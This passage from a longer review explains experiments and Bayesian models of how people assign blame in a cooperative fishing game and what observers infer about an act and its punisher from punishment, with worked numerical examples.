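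In Experiment 3a, 50 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used a slider from "fish" (0) to "clear" (100) to say what one of the fishermen should do. Each participant saw half of the possible situations. For four of the 54 situations, the table shows the probability, in per cent, that the fisherman should clear the road according to each model, and the participants' average slider position.

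| Trees | Strength of the fisherman judged | Strengths of the others | Level-k model | Best results only | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 86 | 50 | 82 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 59 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

In the first situation, participants' judgments matched the level-k model. In the second they were closer to the simpler model, apparently because participants could see that the single best plan was for the two weak men to clear the road and the strong one to fish. The level-k model's answer is less certain because the strong man might also go to the trees, which would waste the weak man's day.

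The level-k model fitted the average ratings best with k = 3 and a softmax parameter of 1.3. It fitted 26 participants better than the simpler model did, and the simpler model was better for the other 24. An earlier analysis of this experiment, in *Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down* (Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015), found the best fit at k = 2. The correlation with average ratings was 0.93 for that version and 0.91 for the simpler model. So the ratings do not show how many steps people think ahead, and perhaps half of the participants did not think in steps at all.

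Participants also responded to something that neither model includes. With strengths of 2, 2 and 3, any one man can clear the road whether one or two trees have fallen, so every combination of actions earns the same in both cases. But the average rating for a man of strength 2 was 47 with one tree and 75 with two. Perhaps participants saw two trees as a natural job for someone who can move exactly two.

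### How much blame each one gets

The blame model has two parts, consistent with the earlier evidence that people consider both what an action reveals about a person and how much it contributed to the result. The first part is irrationality, which is one minus the probability that the level-k model gives to the fisherman's action. In the example with two trees, the model gives A a 75 per cent probability of clearing the road and a 25 per cent probability of fishing. A fished, so his irrationality is 0.75, compared with only 0.01 for B.

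The second part is pivotality:

pivotality = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other fishermen who would have had to act differently for this fisherman's choice to bring about the best result. If A alone had cleared the road, the village would have sold five sacks, so N is 0 and his pivotality is 1. The same goes for C. B's pivotality is 0, because he fishes in every combination that gives the best result. If B had gone to clear the trees while A and C fished, A could have brought about the best result only if B had fished instead, so A's pivotality would have been 1/2.

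The formula comes from *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), in which Chockler and Halpern wanted to measure causation by degree. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, yet it seems wrong to say that none of the voters caused the victory. Five other people would have had to switch before one person's vote decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

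Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which in their account depends on what a person knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions. Davis and colleagues borrow only the measure of responsibility, and use irrationality to account for what the fisherman could have worked out in advance.

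In Experiment 3b, 59 people rated how much each fisherman was to blame in about 20 of 60 situations in which the village had missed the best result. Before starting, they had to identify the right action in at least six of seven practice situations. The researchers standardised the ratings, so that 0 is a participant's own average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The fitted equation was:

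blame = −0.95 + 0.69 × pivotality + 1.19 × irrationality

For A, this gives −0.95 + 0.69 × 1 + 1.19 × 0.75 = 0.63. For B, it gives about −0.94. Participants' average ratings were 0.49 and 0.53 for the two men of strength 2, and −0.68 for the man of strength 3.

Another pair of situations shows what pivotality adds. Three trees blocked the road, and the men's strengths were 2, 1 and 3. When all three men fished, participants put most of the blame on the strongest, who could have cleared the road alone. His rating was 1.02, compared with −0.62 for the man of strength 2. In the other situation, the weakest man went to the trees and the other two still fished. The man of strength 2 could then have cleared the road by joining the weakest. The rating for the man of strength 2 rose to −0.17, while the strongest man's fell slightly to 0.89.

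Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado had found the same effect in *Finding fault* (2012). In their team game, one player had a substitute whose success could make up for her failure, and two other players also had to succeed. When all four failed, her average blame rating was 5.75. It fell to 3.69 when her substitute succeeded, and rose to 6.95 when the two others succeeded and a success by either her or her substitute would have won the game.

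Across all the situations in Experiment 3b, the correlation with the blame ratings was 0.73 for pivotality alone, 0.77 for irrationality alone and 0.83 for both. In cross-validation, the combined model beat irrationality alone by more than eight standard errors. The combined model was the best for 36 of the 59 participants, each single-factor model was the best for 10, and a baseline with neither factor was the best for 3. Allen and colleagues reported higher correlations from largely the same data (0.82, 0.85 and 0.91), but they adjusted the level-k model to fit the blame ratings. Davis and colleagues took the level-k model's settings from Experiment 3a, which is a better test of whether people blame others for departing from what they should have done.

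The model predicts too much blame for people who clear the road when somebody else is already doing so. In one situation, three men of strength 3 faced three trees. Two cleared the road and one fished, so the village sold three sacks when it could have sold six. The model predicts a rating of 0.62 for each of the two who cleared, but participants gave them −0.14 and 0.13. Allen and colleagues noticed similar cases and suggested that people blame someone less if the village would have sold nothing without him.

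They also tried a version of pivotality that measures how close a fisherman came to determining whether the village sold anything. Its correlation with blame was only 0.39 across all situations, but 0.70 in those where the village had sold nothing. People therefore seem to treat total failure differently from a disappointing day, whereas the formula treats every result short of the best the same.

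### Adding or multiplying

The equation adds the two parts, so a fisherman can be blamed for one without the other. Rescaled to sum to 1, the fitted weights are about 0.63 for irrationality and 0.37 for pivotality. A completely irrational action that made no difference would then score 0.63, and a completely rational one that decided the outcome would score 0.37. If the two parts were multiplied instead, both actions would score 0.

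Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the first of these scores is implausible, since people do not usually blame someone for an outcome he had nothing to do with. They point to a model that Petrocelli and colleagues proposed in 2011, which multiplies how easily we can imagine a person having acted differently by how likely this would have been to change the outcome.

An observer needs to know which formula evaluators use. If they multiply, even moderate blame means the actor did something both wrong and consequential. If they add, the same blame might mean that he made a foolish choice with little effect, or that he made a reasonable one and had bad luck.

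The fishermen game cannot settle the question because it has no clear example of a plainly wrong choice that made no difference, which is where the two formulas disagree most. A man's pivotality is 0 only if every combination that gives the best result includes what he did, and in that case he probably did what he should have. Davis and colleagues suggest that future experiments could include people whose actions had no effect on the outcome.

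### From blame back to the road

In Experiment 3c, participants saw a picture of the village with some facts missing and learned whether each fisherman had received low, medium or high blame. They had to fill in the number of trees, a fisherman's strength or what he had done. Each of the 36 scenarios had one to three missing facts.

The model starts by treating all possible situations as equally likely, except those in which the village did as well as it could, since nobody would then deserve blame. It then scores the labels as the coffee model did, but compares them with the blame the forward model predicts for each fisherman and multiplies the three likelihoods. The best-fitting spread σ was 0.3.

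In a variant of the first example, the observer doesn't know the number of trees. The observer does know that the strengths are 2, 3 and 2, that everyone fished, and that A and C received high blame and B low blame. With the rescaled weights, two trees would give a predicted blame of 0.63 × 0.75 + 0.37, or about 0.84, for A and C, and about 0.01 for B, which is close to the blame they received. With three trees, B should have cleared the road alone, so the predictions are reversed, at about 0.03 for A and C and 0.99 for B. Three trees are therefore almost impossible. But one tree gives exactly the same predictions as two, so each has a posterior of 0.5. However accurate the blame is, the observer cannot use it to work out whether one or two trees fell, because the difference did not affect what anyone should have done.

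To predict which answers participants will choose, the model applies another softmax rule to these posteriors, with a fitted parameter of 1.2. In this example, it predicts that 39 per cent will say one tree, 39 per cent two and 22 per cent three, although the posterior for three trees is almost zero. Even if the posterior for one of three answers were 1, the model would predict that only 62 per cent of people would choose it, so the fitted model allows for many mistakes or guesses.

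Participants did use the blame to infer how many trees there had been. In one scenario, two men of strength 1 and one of strength 3 had all gone fishing. When the weak men received high blame and the strong man low blame, participants most often inferred that there had been one tree, which either of the weak men could have moved. When the blame was reversed, they most often inferred three trees, which the strong man could have cleared alone.

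Participants could also make inferences with less information. In another scenario, they knew only that a man of strength 2 had fished and received low blame, while two men of strength 1 had received high blame. Participants most often inferred that the weaker men had also fished and that a single tree had blocked the road.

### When irrationality and pivotality disagree

The researchers chose some scenarios in which the two parts of the blame model lead to different answers. In one, two men of strength 2 and one of strength 1 all went to clear the road, so nobody caught any fish. The two stronger men received high blame and the weak man low blame. The table uses the level-k predictions from Experiment 3a to show how irrational and how pivotal each man would have been for each possible number of trees.

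| Trees | Irrationality of the stronger men | Irrationality of the weak man | Pivotality of the stronger men | Pivotality of the weak man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 |

If blame depends on irrationality, the best answer is one tree, because the weak man could have cleared it alone and the other two clearly should have fished. If it depends on pivotality, the best answer is three trees. Clearing the road then took the weak man and one of the stronger men, so either stronger man could have produced the best result by fishing instead. Participants mostly chose one tree.

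This was typical of the inferences, which Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg first published in *Who went fishing?* (2021). Across all the scenarios, predictions based on irrationality alone had a correlation of 0.84 with participants' answers, compared with 0.64 for pivotality alone and 0.85 for a mixture that gave irrationality 90 per cent of the weight. The combined model again did better than either part in the 2025 analysis, which took the weights from the blame ratings instead of fitting them to the inferences. But the 2021 figures show that observers relied little on pivotality, although it had clearly affected the blame ratings in Experiment 3b.

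As with the coffee errands, people drawing inferences seem to have ignored part of what matters to people giving evaluations. *Who went fishing?* offers a similar explanation. To judge how pivotal a man was, an observer must imagine each possible situation and ask what would have happened if the man or others had acted differently. Judging whether he did the right thing takes less work, since it does not depend on what the others actually did. An observer who takes this shortcut will sometimes conclude that a man acted foolishly, even though he was blamed mainly because his choice turned out to be decisive.

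Observers also seem to have considered how much fish a man wasted, which the model leaves out. In one of the 2021 scenarios, a man of unknown strength had gone to the trees, and participants thought his strength was more likely to be 1 than 3. Under the irrationality model, neither was more likely. The researchers suggest that participants expected a man to be blamed heavily for wasting three sacks of fish, but less for wasting one. This fits the blame ratings, which also depended on how much the village had managed to sell.

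### Who took part, and who did the blaming

The inference experiment began with 90 people, and the researchers excluded 40 for failing at least one of two attention checks. They had set this rule in advance, and automated accounts were a known problem on Mechanical Turk when they ran the study in January 2021. But the checks asked how many sacks the village would sell in a given situation, so the checks also removed attentive people who did not understand the game. The results describe people who could work out the consequences of each choice, and probably overestimate how well people in general would do.

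The remaining 50 also had some practice before drawing any inferences. They worked out what the fishermen should do in three situations and assigned low, medium or high blame in three others. This was sensible because the game was unfamiliar, but it prompted them to think about how choices lead to blame just before they had to reason in the other direction. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a minister is to blame for a failed bill gets no such prompt.

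The instructions did not identify the evaluator either. Participants learned only how much each fisherman "was to blame" and that the fishermen were not blaming each other. They had no reason to suspect a grudge or a mistake, so they could treat the labels almost as facts about the situation. If B had blamed A and C, an observer might have wondered whether he was protecting himself.

### Careless or uncaring

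Participants inferred how strong the fishermen were, what they had done and how many trees had fallen. The researchers did not ask participants whether any of the fishermen cared about the village. Davis and colleagues say that a man who does the wrong thing either doesn't care or hasn't thought hard enough, and that people blame him either way. This interpretation is reasonable, but an observer of the game cannot tell which is true.

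The reason is that the fishermen share everything equally. If the village sells S sacks, each man gets S/3 and the other two together get 2S/3. For a man whose welfare trade-off ratio towards each of the others is λ, the utility is:

U = S/3 + λ · 2S/3 = (S/3)(1 + 2λ)

As long as λ is above −0.5, he wants the village to sell as much as possible. A completely selfish man (λ = 0) therefore wants the same result as a devoted one.

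His ratio can still affect how reliably he chooses. If he values the others as much as himself, each sack is worth three times as much to him as to a selfish man, so under softmax choice he makes fewer mistakes. But softmax choice multiplies utility by β, which measures how reliably a person picks the best option, so his choices can reveal only the product β(1 + 2λ). A selfish man with a β of 3 will behave exactly like a devoted man with a β of 1. An observer who hears that someone deserves high blame and concludes that he does not care is therefore making an assumption about his β.

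Suppose the observer assumes that a fisherman who cares chooses as the level-k model predicts, that one who does not care tosses a coin, and that both kinds are equally common. In the first example, a caring man in A's position would fish 25 per cent of the time. If the observer learns from the blame that A fished, the probability that A does not care is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. With three trees, B should have cleared the road, and a caring man in his position would fish only 2 per cent of the time. If the observer learns from the blame that B fished anyway, the probability that B does not care is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02), or about 0.96. Failing to do an obvious duty is therefore much stronger evidence of indifference than guessing wrong about who else will turn up.

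To learn about the fishermen's values without that assumption, researchers would have to give them something to gain at each other's expense. Allen and colleagues suggest a variation in which the men keep half of the fish they catch. In the first example, the village would still do best if either A or C cleared the road, but whoever did would go home with one sack less than the other. Each would then have a selfish reason to go fishing and hope that the other cleared the trees.

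## Punishment by an authority: judging the act and the punisher together

Participants in the fishermen game did not know who was assigning blame, but punishment usually comes from a known authority, such as a parent, a judge or an employer, whom observers may or may not trust. When university leaders suspended students during the protests on many campuses in the spring of 2024, some people concluded that the protests had broken reasonable rules. Others concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' cause, and thought no worse of the protests.

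Setayesh Radkani, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe use this example in *What people learn from punishment*, a 2025 study of how observers judge an act and its punisher together. It extends a 2023 paper by Radkani and Saxe with the same main title. In an earlier review, *Punishment* (2019), Raihani and Bshary suggested that people's response to punishment depends on the motives they attribute to the punisher, but found that researchers had seldom studied why people attribute one motive rather than another.

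### What the authority weighs

In the 2025 model, an authority has caught someone doing something and chooses a response p, which may be harsh, mild or nothing at all. Each response has up to three kinds of consequence. It can cost or benefit the authority (U_self). It can harm the actor, whom the researchers call the target (U_target, which is zero if the authority does nothing and negative otherwise). And it can be more or less proportionate to the wrongness of the act (U_justice). The authority adds these up:

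U(p) = α_target · U_target(p) + α₀ · α_justice · U_justice(p) + α₁ · α_self · U_self(p)

The weights α_target, α_justice and α_self represent the authority's motives, while α₀ and α₁ are constants. The weights for justice and selfishness run from 0 to 1. The weight on the actor, α_target, runs from −0.5 for an authority who wants to hurt them to 0.5 for one who wants to protect them, and is near zero for an impartial authority.

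U_justice depends on how harsh the response is. Harshness rises with the harm to the actor, falls with the wrongness of the act, and is zero when the two balance. U_justice is highest at zero harshness and falls if the response is too lenient or too harsh. A further constant sets how much worse it is to punish too much than too little. The authority then chooses a response using the softmax rule.

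The observer inverts this model, as in other cases of inverse planning, but must infer the three weights and the wrongness of the act from a single response. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why these four unknowns depend on each other. Wrongness and harm both run from 0 to 1, and the harm is 0.5 for mild punishment and 1 for harsh. Harshness is harm minus wrongness, excess and leniency count equally, α₀ is 1, and the authority has nothing to gain or lose. A fair authority has a justice weight of 1 and no bias, while a hostile one has a justice weight of 0.2 and a weight of −0.5 on the actor. The table gives the utility of each response.

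| Authority and act | Nothing | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, serious act | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fair, harmless act | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Hostile, serious act | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Hostile, harmless act | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The fair authority prefers harsh punishment for the serious act and none for the harmless one. The hostile authority prefers harsh punishment for both, so its decision is weak evidence of how serious the act was.

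### Four conclusions from one punishment

Probabilities make the difference easier to see. These figures are invented too. Suppose a just authority punishes an act harshly with probability 0.8 if it was wrong and 0.1 if it was not, while a biased authority punishes harshly with probability 0.7 in either case. An observer who is certain that the authority is just, and thinks the act equally likely to be wrong or harmless, concludes:

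P(wrong | harsh punishment) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

An observer who is certain that the authority is biased stays at 0.5, since the punishment was just as likely whatever the actor had done.

Other observers may know whether the act was wrong but be unsure whether the authority is just or biased. If they start with even odds on the authority and are certain that the act was wrong, the probability that the authority is just becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 0.53. If they are certain that the act was harmless, it becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 0.125. Punishing a harmless act therefore damages the authority's reputation much more than punishing a wrong one improves it, because a biased authority would probably have punished the wrong act too.

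An observer who starts undecided about both questions ends up with a probability of 0.65 that the act was wrong and 0.39 that the authority is just. These two beliefs are now connected, as the beliefs about George's effort and his role as leader were after Andrew blamed him. If she later learns that the act was harmless, her probability that the authority is just drops to 0.125, and if she learns that the act was wrong, that probability rises to 0.53.

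### Daxing in invented societies

People already have opinions about real crimes and real judges, so Radkani and colleagues made up both. In one scenario, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's jats. In others, the actor might lose a privilege or have to do an unpleasant task. An earlier experiment also used made-up acts. According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers asked 270 adults to imagine an alien universe where "blicking" and "gomping" occur, and in this line of research people thought punished acts were more harmful than identical unpunished ones.

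All the participants in the 2025 studies were English-speaking adults in the United States. In the first study, 358 people each read six scenarios. One stated that the authority cared about justice, and one that it did not particularly care. Three stated how harmful and how common the act was, to present it as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong. The sixth gave no such information. Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's bias, selfishness and concern for justice on seven-point scales, or answered that they didn't know. They then rated these again for each of the three responses the authority might have chosen.

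The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the authority punished than when it did nothing. The researchers report some of these figures directly, and the others follow from the differences they report between conditions.

| What the scenario stated | Judgement | Effect of punishment, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The authority cares about justice | Wrongness of the act | 1.3 |
| The authority does not particularly care about justice | Wrongness of the act | 0.7 |
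| The act is not wrong | Wrongness of the act | 0.3 |
| The act is wrong | Authority's concern for justice | 2.2 |
| The act is somewhat wrong | Authority's concern for justice | 1.0 |
| The act is not wrong | Authority's concern for justice | −1.5 |

If the authority cared about justice, participants judged the act 0.6 points more wrong after harsh punishment than after mild punishment. Harsh punishment of a wrong act also made the authority seem 0.5 points more concerned with justice than mild punishment did, but when the act was only somewhat wrong, severity made no difference to this impression.

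Punishment by the less just authority still changed judgements of the act, whereas punishment by the biased authority in the illustration did not. This is reasonable because an authority that doesn't particularly care about justice is very different from one that is certain to be biased. In the 2023 experiment, with 100 participants and five conditions, Radkani and Saxe also found that people more often answered "I don't know" about the act when the authority was less just.

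Participants thought an authority was biased against the actor if it punished a harmless act, and biased in the actor's favour if it ignored a serious one. In the 2023 experiment, doing nothing about a very harmful act changed opinions of the authority's concern for justice more than any other response. Punishing such an act changed them only a little, apparently because people expected punishment.

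Nobody asked the participants what they thought of Tudo. To infer Tudo's values from the punishment, an observer would also have to judge whether Tudo knew that daxing was wrong and did it anyway. An observer who distrusts Paji has learned little about daxing, and so has little basis for judging Tudo. Even an observer who trusts Paji completely may have learned only that Tudo broke a rule he had never heard of.

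### How well the model predicted changes of mind

Radkani and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted the change in participants' ratings from before the punishment to after it, because the later ratings alone are too easy to predict. If a scenario has just described daxing as seriously harmful, participants will rate it as wrong whatever Paji does. In cross-validation across the six scenarios, the average correlation was 0.93 for changes in judged wrongness, 0.76 for concern for justice, 0.96 for bias and 0.32 for selfishness. The correlation for selfishness was low partly because the authority never stood to gain or lose anything in this study, so there was little change to predict.

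The second of two further studies, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was the actor's ally, a competitor or neither. When participants were unsure about the act, they learned more about it if an ally punished or a competitor did nothing, which are responses that bias would not explain. The effect was clear when participants knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice, but narrowly missed statistical significance when they had read that the authority was just.

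In the third study, 361 people read about authorities who would gain from punishing, lose from it, or do neither. Participants saw authorities who acted against their own interests as less selfish and more concerned with justice. However, some participants did not believe what the scenario said about these gains and losses, and a few of the subtler effects appeared only when the researchers used participants' own estimates of the gains and losses.

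Radkani and colleagues kept the constants from the first study to predict how beliefs changed in the other two. For comparison, they fitted separate regressions for each judgement. The simplest used only how much the response hurt the actor, and a second added the consequences for the authority. The table gives the average correlations.

| Judgement | Joint model | Harm to the actor only | Harm and consequences for the authority |
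|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The joint model did better on all four judgements, with a single set of constants. It used the new participants' first ratings only as their starting beliefs, which any Bayesian prediction needs.

The regressions are fairly weak baselines, though. Adding the consequences for the authority lowered the correlation for justice from 0.45 to 0.05, probably because those consequences hardly varied in the first study and the regression fitted noise. More importantly, a regression that adds up separate effects cannot predict that the same punishment will improve an authority's reputation in one case and damage it in another. Even the versions that included participants' prior beliefs about the quantity in question did worse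 than the joint model in the first study. The comparison is good evidence that beliefs about the act and the authority affect each other, but a simpler rule that compares the punishment with the offence might do nearly as well as the joint model.

The design may also have made the effects look larger, because each participant considered all three responses to the same act in turn and could easily compare them. Someone who hears only that Tudo lost half of his jats has to think of the alternatives without help.

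### What the model missed

The model failed to predict two effects in the third study. Participants thought an authority was more selfish if its decision was unjust, whether or not it gained anything. They also thought an authority cared more about justice simply because it had acted against its own interests. In the model, selfishness is only how much weight the authority gives to what it stands to gain or lose, and any link with justice comes from trade-offs between motives. Radkani and colleagues suggest that people's concepts of selfishness and justice are more directly connected than the model assumes. In ordinary speech, people who call a judge selfish may just mean that he is bad.

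The 2025 model also simplifies by assuming that punishments differ only in how much they hurt and whom they benefit. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon distinguish punishments meant to harm the person from punishments directed at the action, and examine whether they communicate different messages. For example, a vandal might lose a week's wages by paying a fine or by spending a week repainting the wall. The model would treat these as the same punishment if they hurt equally.

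The model also leaves out why the authority wants a proportionate response. The authority might want retribution, or to deter this person, or to deter everyone else. Observers who care about these motives would need more than one justice weight, just as they sometimes need to know why a partner gave money.

### When everyone sees the same punishments

A fourth study examined whether people who disagree about an act come closer together as they watch an authority punish it repeatedly. In it, 165 people read that an authority had harshly punished someone for daxing on each of four consecutive days. Beforehand, 57 had learned that daxing was harmful and wrong, and 56 that it was harmless. The remaining 52 knew nothing about daxing but had learned that the authority cared about justice.

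Radkani and colleagues combined these groups into two imaginary societies. One consisted of the people who thought daxing was wrong and those who trusted the authority. After four punishments, the two groups' averages differed by only 0.05 points on the wrongness of daxing and 0.31 points on the authority's concern for justice. With groups of this size, the true gaps could be up to about two-thirds of a point, but the groups had reached similar views.

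The other society consisted of people who thought daxing was wrong and people who thought it was harmless. After the same four punishments, the two groups were still 2.00 points apart on how wrong daxing was. They had also come to disagree about the authority by 1.66 points, although neither group had known anything about its motives at the start.

Both groups may have reasoned well. Suppose the invented probabilities from before apply, and two observers, Ann and Ben, both give the authority a 50 per cent chance of being just. Ann thinks the act is 90 per cent likely to be wrong, and Ben thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be harmless.

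| | Ann, act wrong | Ben, act wrong | Ann, authority just | Ben, authority just |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one harsh punishment | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| After four harsh punishments | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Ben becomes less sure that the act is harmless, but he mostly changes his beliefs about the authority, because he can attribute the punishments to its bias and keep his view of the act. Their disagreement about the act shrinks from 80 percentage points to 73, but they now also differ by 46 points about the authority.

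More punishments of the same kind won't help much. Ben might learn more from a case on which he and Ann agree. If both start with even odds that the authority is just, and then see it decline to punish something they know to be harmless, their probability that it is just rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. After one harsh punishment for the disputed act, Ben's probability that the act was wrong would then be 0.26 instead of 0.17. This assumes that a biased authority treats everyone badly. If Ben suspects bias against people who do this particular thing, leniency toward other acts is weak evidence that the authority is being just here. Radkani and colleagues did not test such a sequence.

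The members of the two societies each read the story alone and never met. The study therefore shows that shared evidence can leave people divided even without pressure from a group or a partisan newspaper. It does not show how much this effect contributes to divisions in real societies.

The researchers did look at participants' existing differences. In the first study, before participants knew the authority's response, those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures deference to authority and the wish to punish people who break norms, thought the act was more wrong and the authority more just. These differences remained after the authority harshly punished an act described as somewhat wrong. The model predicted that the differences would persist or grow over four more punishments, which the researchers simulated but did not show to participants.

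The same reasoning applies when an authority corrects a false claim. *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief* (Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe, 2024) models observers who watch an authority debunk one side's view. Observers can take the correction as evidence about the claim or as evidence that the authority favours the other side. As with punishment, observers who all receive the same information may still disagree more afterwards.

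### Acts that people already know

The invented societies gave the researchers control, but they don't show how much punishment changes people's minds about familiar acts, though there is some evidence that it can. In research by Depoorter and Vanneste, reviewed by Radkani and Saxe, young adults who had never shared music files judged file sharing less ethical the more severe the penalty they learned of. Even stating the law without mentioning a penalty may have an effect. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, reports that people judged the same behaviour more wrong if they had read that it was illegal.

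Young adults who had shared files thought file sharing less unethical when the penalty was more severe. Punishment never had this reverse effect in the 2025 experiments, although it changed opinions of the act less among participants who distrusted the authority. Radkani and colleagues say that to produce the effect, the model would need observers who believe an authority benefits from suppressing acts that are right. Suppose Ben thinks that a corrupt government punishes honest journalism with probability 0.8 and dishonest journalism with probability 0.3. If he starts undecided about whether an imprisoned journalist was honest, learning of her punishment lowers his probability of dishonesty from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 0.27.

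The preprint *The Limits of Legitimacy* reports four experiments in which people's moral agreement with an offence mattered more than their opinion of the punisher. Those who agreed with what the offender had done thought the punisher less legitimate and the punishment less of a deterrent, and a sample of criminals gave similar results. The legitimacy of the punisher had only a mixed effect on moral judgements, as the joint model predicts for acts on which people have firm views. In the 2025 studies too, punishment hardly changed judgements of acts that participants already considered harmless. The joint model would be in doubt if trust in the punisher made no difference even when people knew nothing about an act.

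The effect of trust might be easier to find with rules, since a rule's purpose is often unclear. Radkani, Qian and Saxe, in *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*, used 50 realistic rules, ranging from very good to very bad. They propose that people who see an authority as impartial, competent and benevolent infer better intentions behind its rules, and so are more willing to accept them.

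### Punishment as a message

A punishment can work without hurting if observers infer from it what is wrong. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested this in four experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. Participants expected a harmless punishment that communicated disapproval to be as effective as one that did harm, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. Participants also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected others to learn more from it when the message was easier to work out.

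These results are hard to explain if punishment deters only by harming the offender, because a harmless punishment should then deter nobody. However, they concern what people expect punishment to do, and offenders may not behave as expected. The results also complicate the 2025 model, which treats a harmless response as no response. To include a harmless reprimand, the model would need to let authorities express disapproval without doing harm.

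The person punished is also an observer, usually with strong views about the act. *Making sense of punishment* (de Vel-Palumbo, 2023) reports four studies with 1,189 participants on how offenders interpret a punisher's motives. The findings suggest that the interpretation depends partly on whether the punisher communicates the decision respectfully. An authority that is sure of its own good intentions may choose a harsh punishment to show how serious the offence was, but an offender who is sure the offence was trivial may conclude that the authority has something against him.

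### Punishing with an audience in mind

So far, the authority has chosen a response without considering what people will think of it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, had already modelled punishers who do consider this. They began with a "base punisher", who weighs the consequences for itself, for the target and for society. A "communicative punisher" also cares about its reputation:

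U_communicative(a) = U_base(a) + α_reputation · P(desired impression | a)

To calculate the last term, the punisher imagines an audience that sees action a and infers the punisher's motives from it. The weight α_reputation measures how much the punisher cares about that audience.

In an invented example, Carla wants to look unselfish and can pay to punish a cheat. Her audience thinks that unselfish and selfish people are equally common, and that an unselfish person would pay with probability 0.6 and a selfish one with probability 0.1. If she punishes, the probability they assign to her being unselfish is 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86. If she doesn't, it is 0.4 / 1.3, or 0.31. With a reputation weight of 5, the better impression is worth 5 × (0.86 − 0.31) = 2.75 units to her, which may be more than the punishment costs.

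Now suppose Carla gets a small reward for punishing, and the audience expects selfish people to take it with probability 0.9. If unselfish people still punish with probability 0.6, the audience puts the probability that she is unselfish at 0.4 if she punishes and 0.8 if she refuses. She now loses 2 units of reputation by punishing. A reward worth 1 unit to her can therefore deter her from punishing someone she would have punished without a reward. A reward worth 10 units would outweigh the lost reputation.

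Radkani and colleagues compared the model with experiments from three earlier papers. In one by Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, participants could spend up to $0.45 to punish a person who had divided money unfairly with a stranger. They punished more often and more harshly when an observer would next decide how much money to trust them with. Jordan and Rand found that people were less likely to punish if they had already had a chance to help someone in front of such an observer, presumably because they had less need to show that they could be trusted. Rai found that people punished less for a small reward than for none. When they imagined punishing a colleague for insider trading, a very large reward restored their willingness.

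The model reproduced all these patterns, but the researchers chose its settings by hand instead of fitting them and testing the result on new data. They also gave the audience a low or high value to suit each experiment. So the comparison shows that a concern for reputation could produce the patterns, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. One of the model's odder predictions is that people who care a lot about looking unselfish should punish more readily when it costs them more. The researchers found no experiment that tested this by changing only the cost of punishing.

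The model's audience also assumes, rather naively, that the punisher is a base punisher, who does not care about impressions. If observers know that Carla wants to impress them, they should expect her to pay for the punishment even if she is selfish. If they put the probability that a selfish Carla would punish at 0.5 instead of 0.1, seeing her punish would raise the chance that she is unselfish only from 0.50 to 0.55, so public punishment would be weak evidence of good character.

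Punishing to impress others could also mislead observers about the actor, if people punish acts that do not deserve it. *Punitive but Discerning*, which reports eight studies with 15,472 Americans, found that concern for reputation can lead people to punish when it is unclear that the punishment is deserved, but it did not make them less sensitive to the details of the case. Punishment by someone eager to impress an audience may therefore still be evidence against the actor, though weaker evidence.

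### Teaching a norm or keeping a reputation

*A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the 2022 framework to separate two aims an authority may have when it considers its audience. A "communicative" authority tries to convince the audience that an act is wrong, while a "reputation-aware" one tries to convince the audience that the authority itself is just. The paper simulates both with audiences divided in different ways and to different degrees.

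The example of Ann and Ben shows how the aims can conflict. Suppose half the public thinks like Ann and half like Ben. The authority can punish an offender harshly or more leniently, and the same invented probabilities apply. The table gives the public's average beliefs afterwards.

| Response | Probability that the act was wrong | Probability that the authority is just |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh punishment | 0.56 | 0.35 |
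| Leniency | 0.42 | 0.60 |

An authority that wants people to condemn the act should punish harshly, and one that wants to look just should be lenient. If everyone thought like Ann, harsh punishment would serve both aims, but it would improve the authority's reputation only slightly, to 0.51, compared with 0.47 for leniency. So in this example, even a minority who agree with Ben can make leniency better for the authority's reputation.

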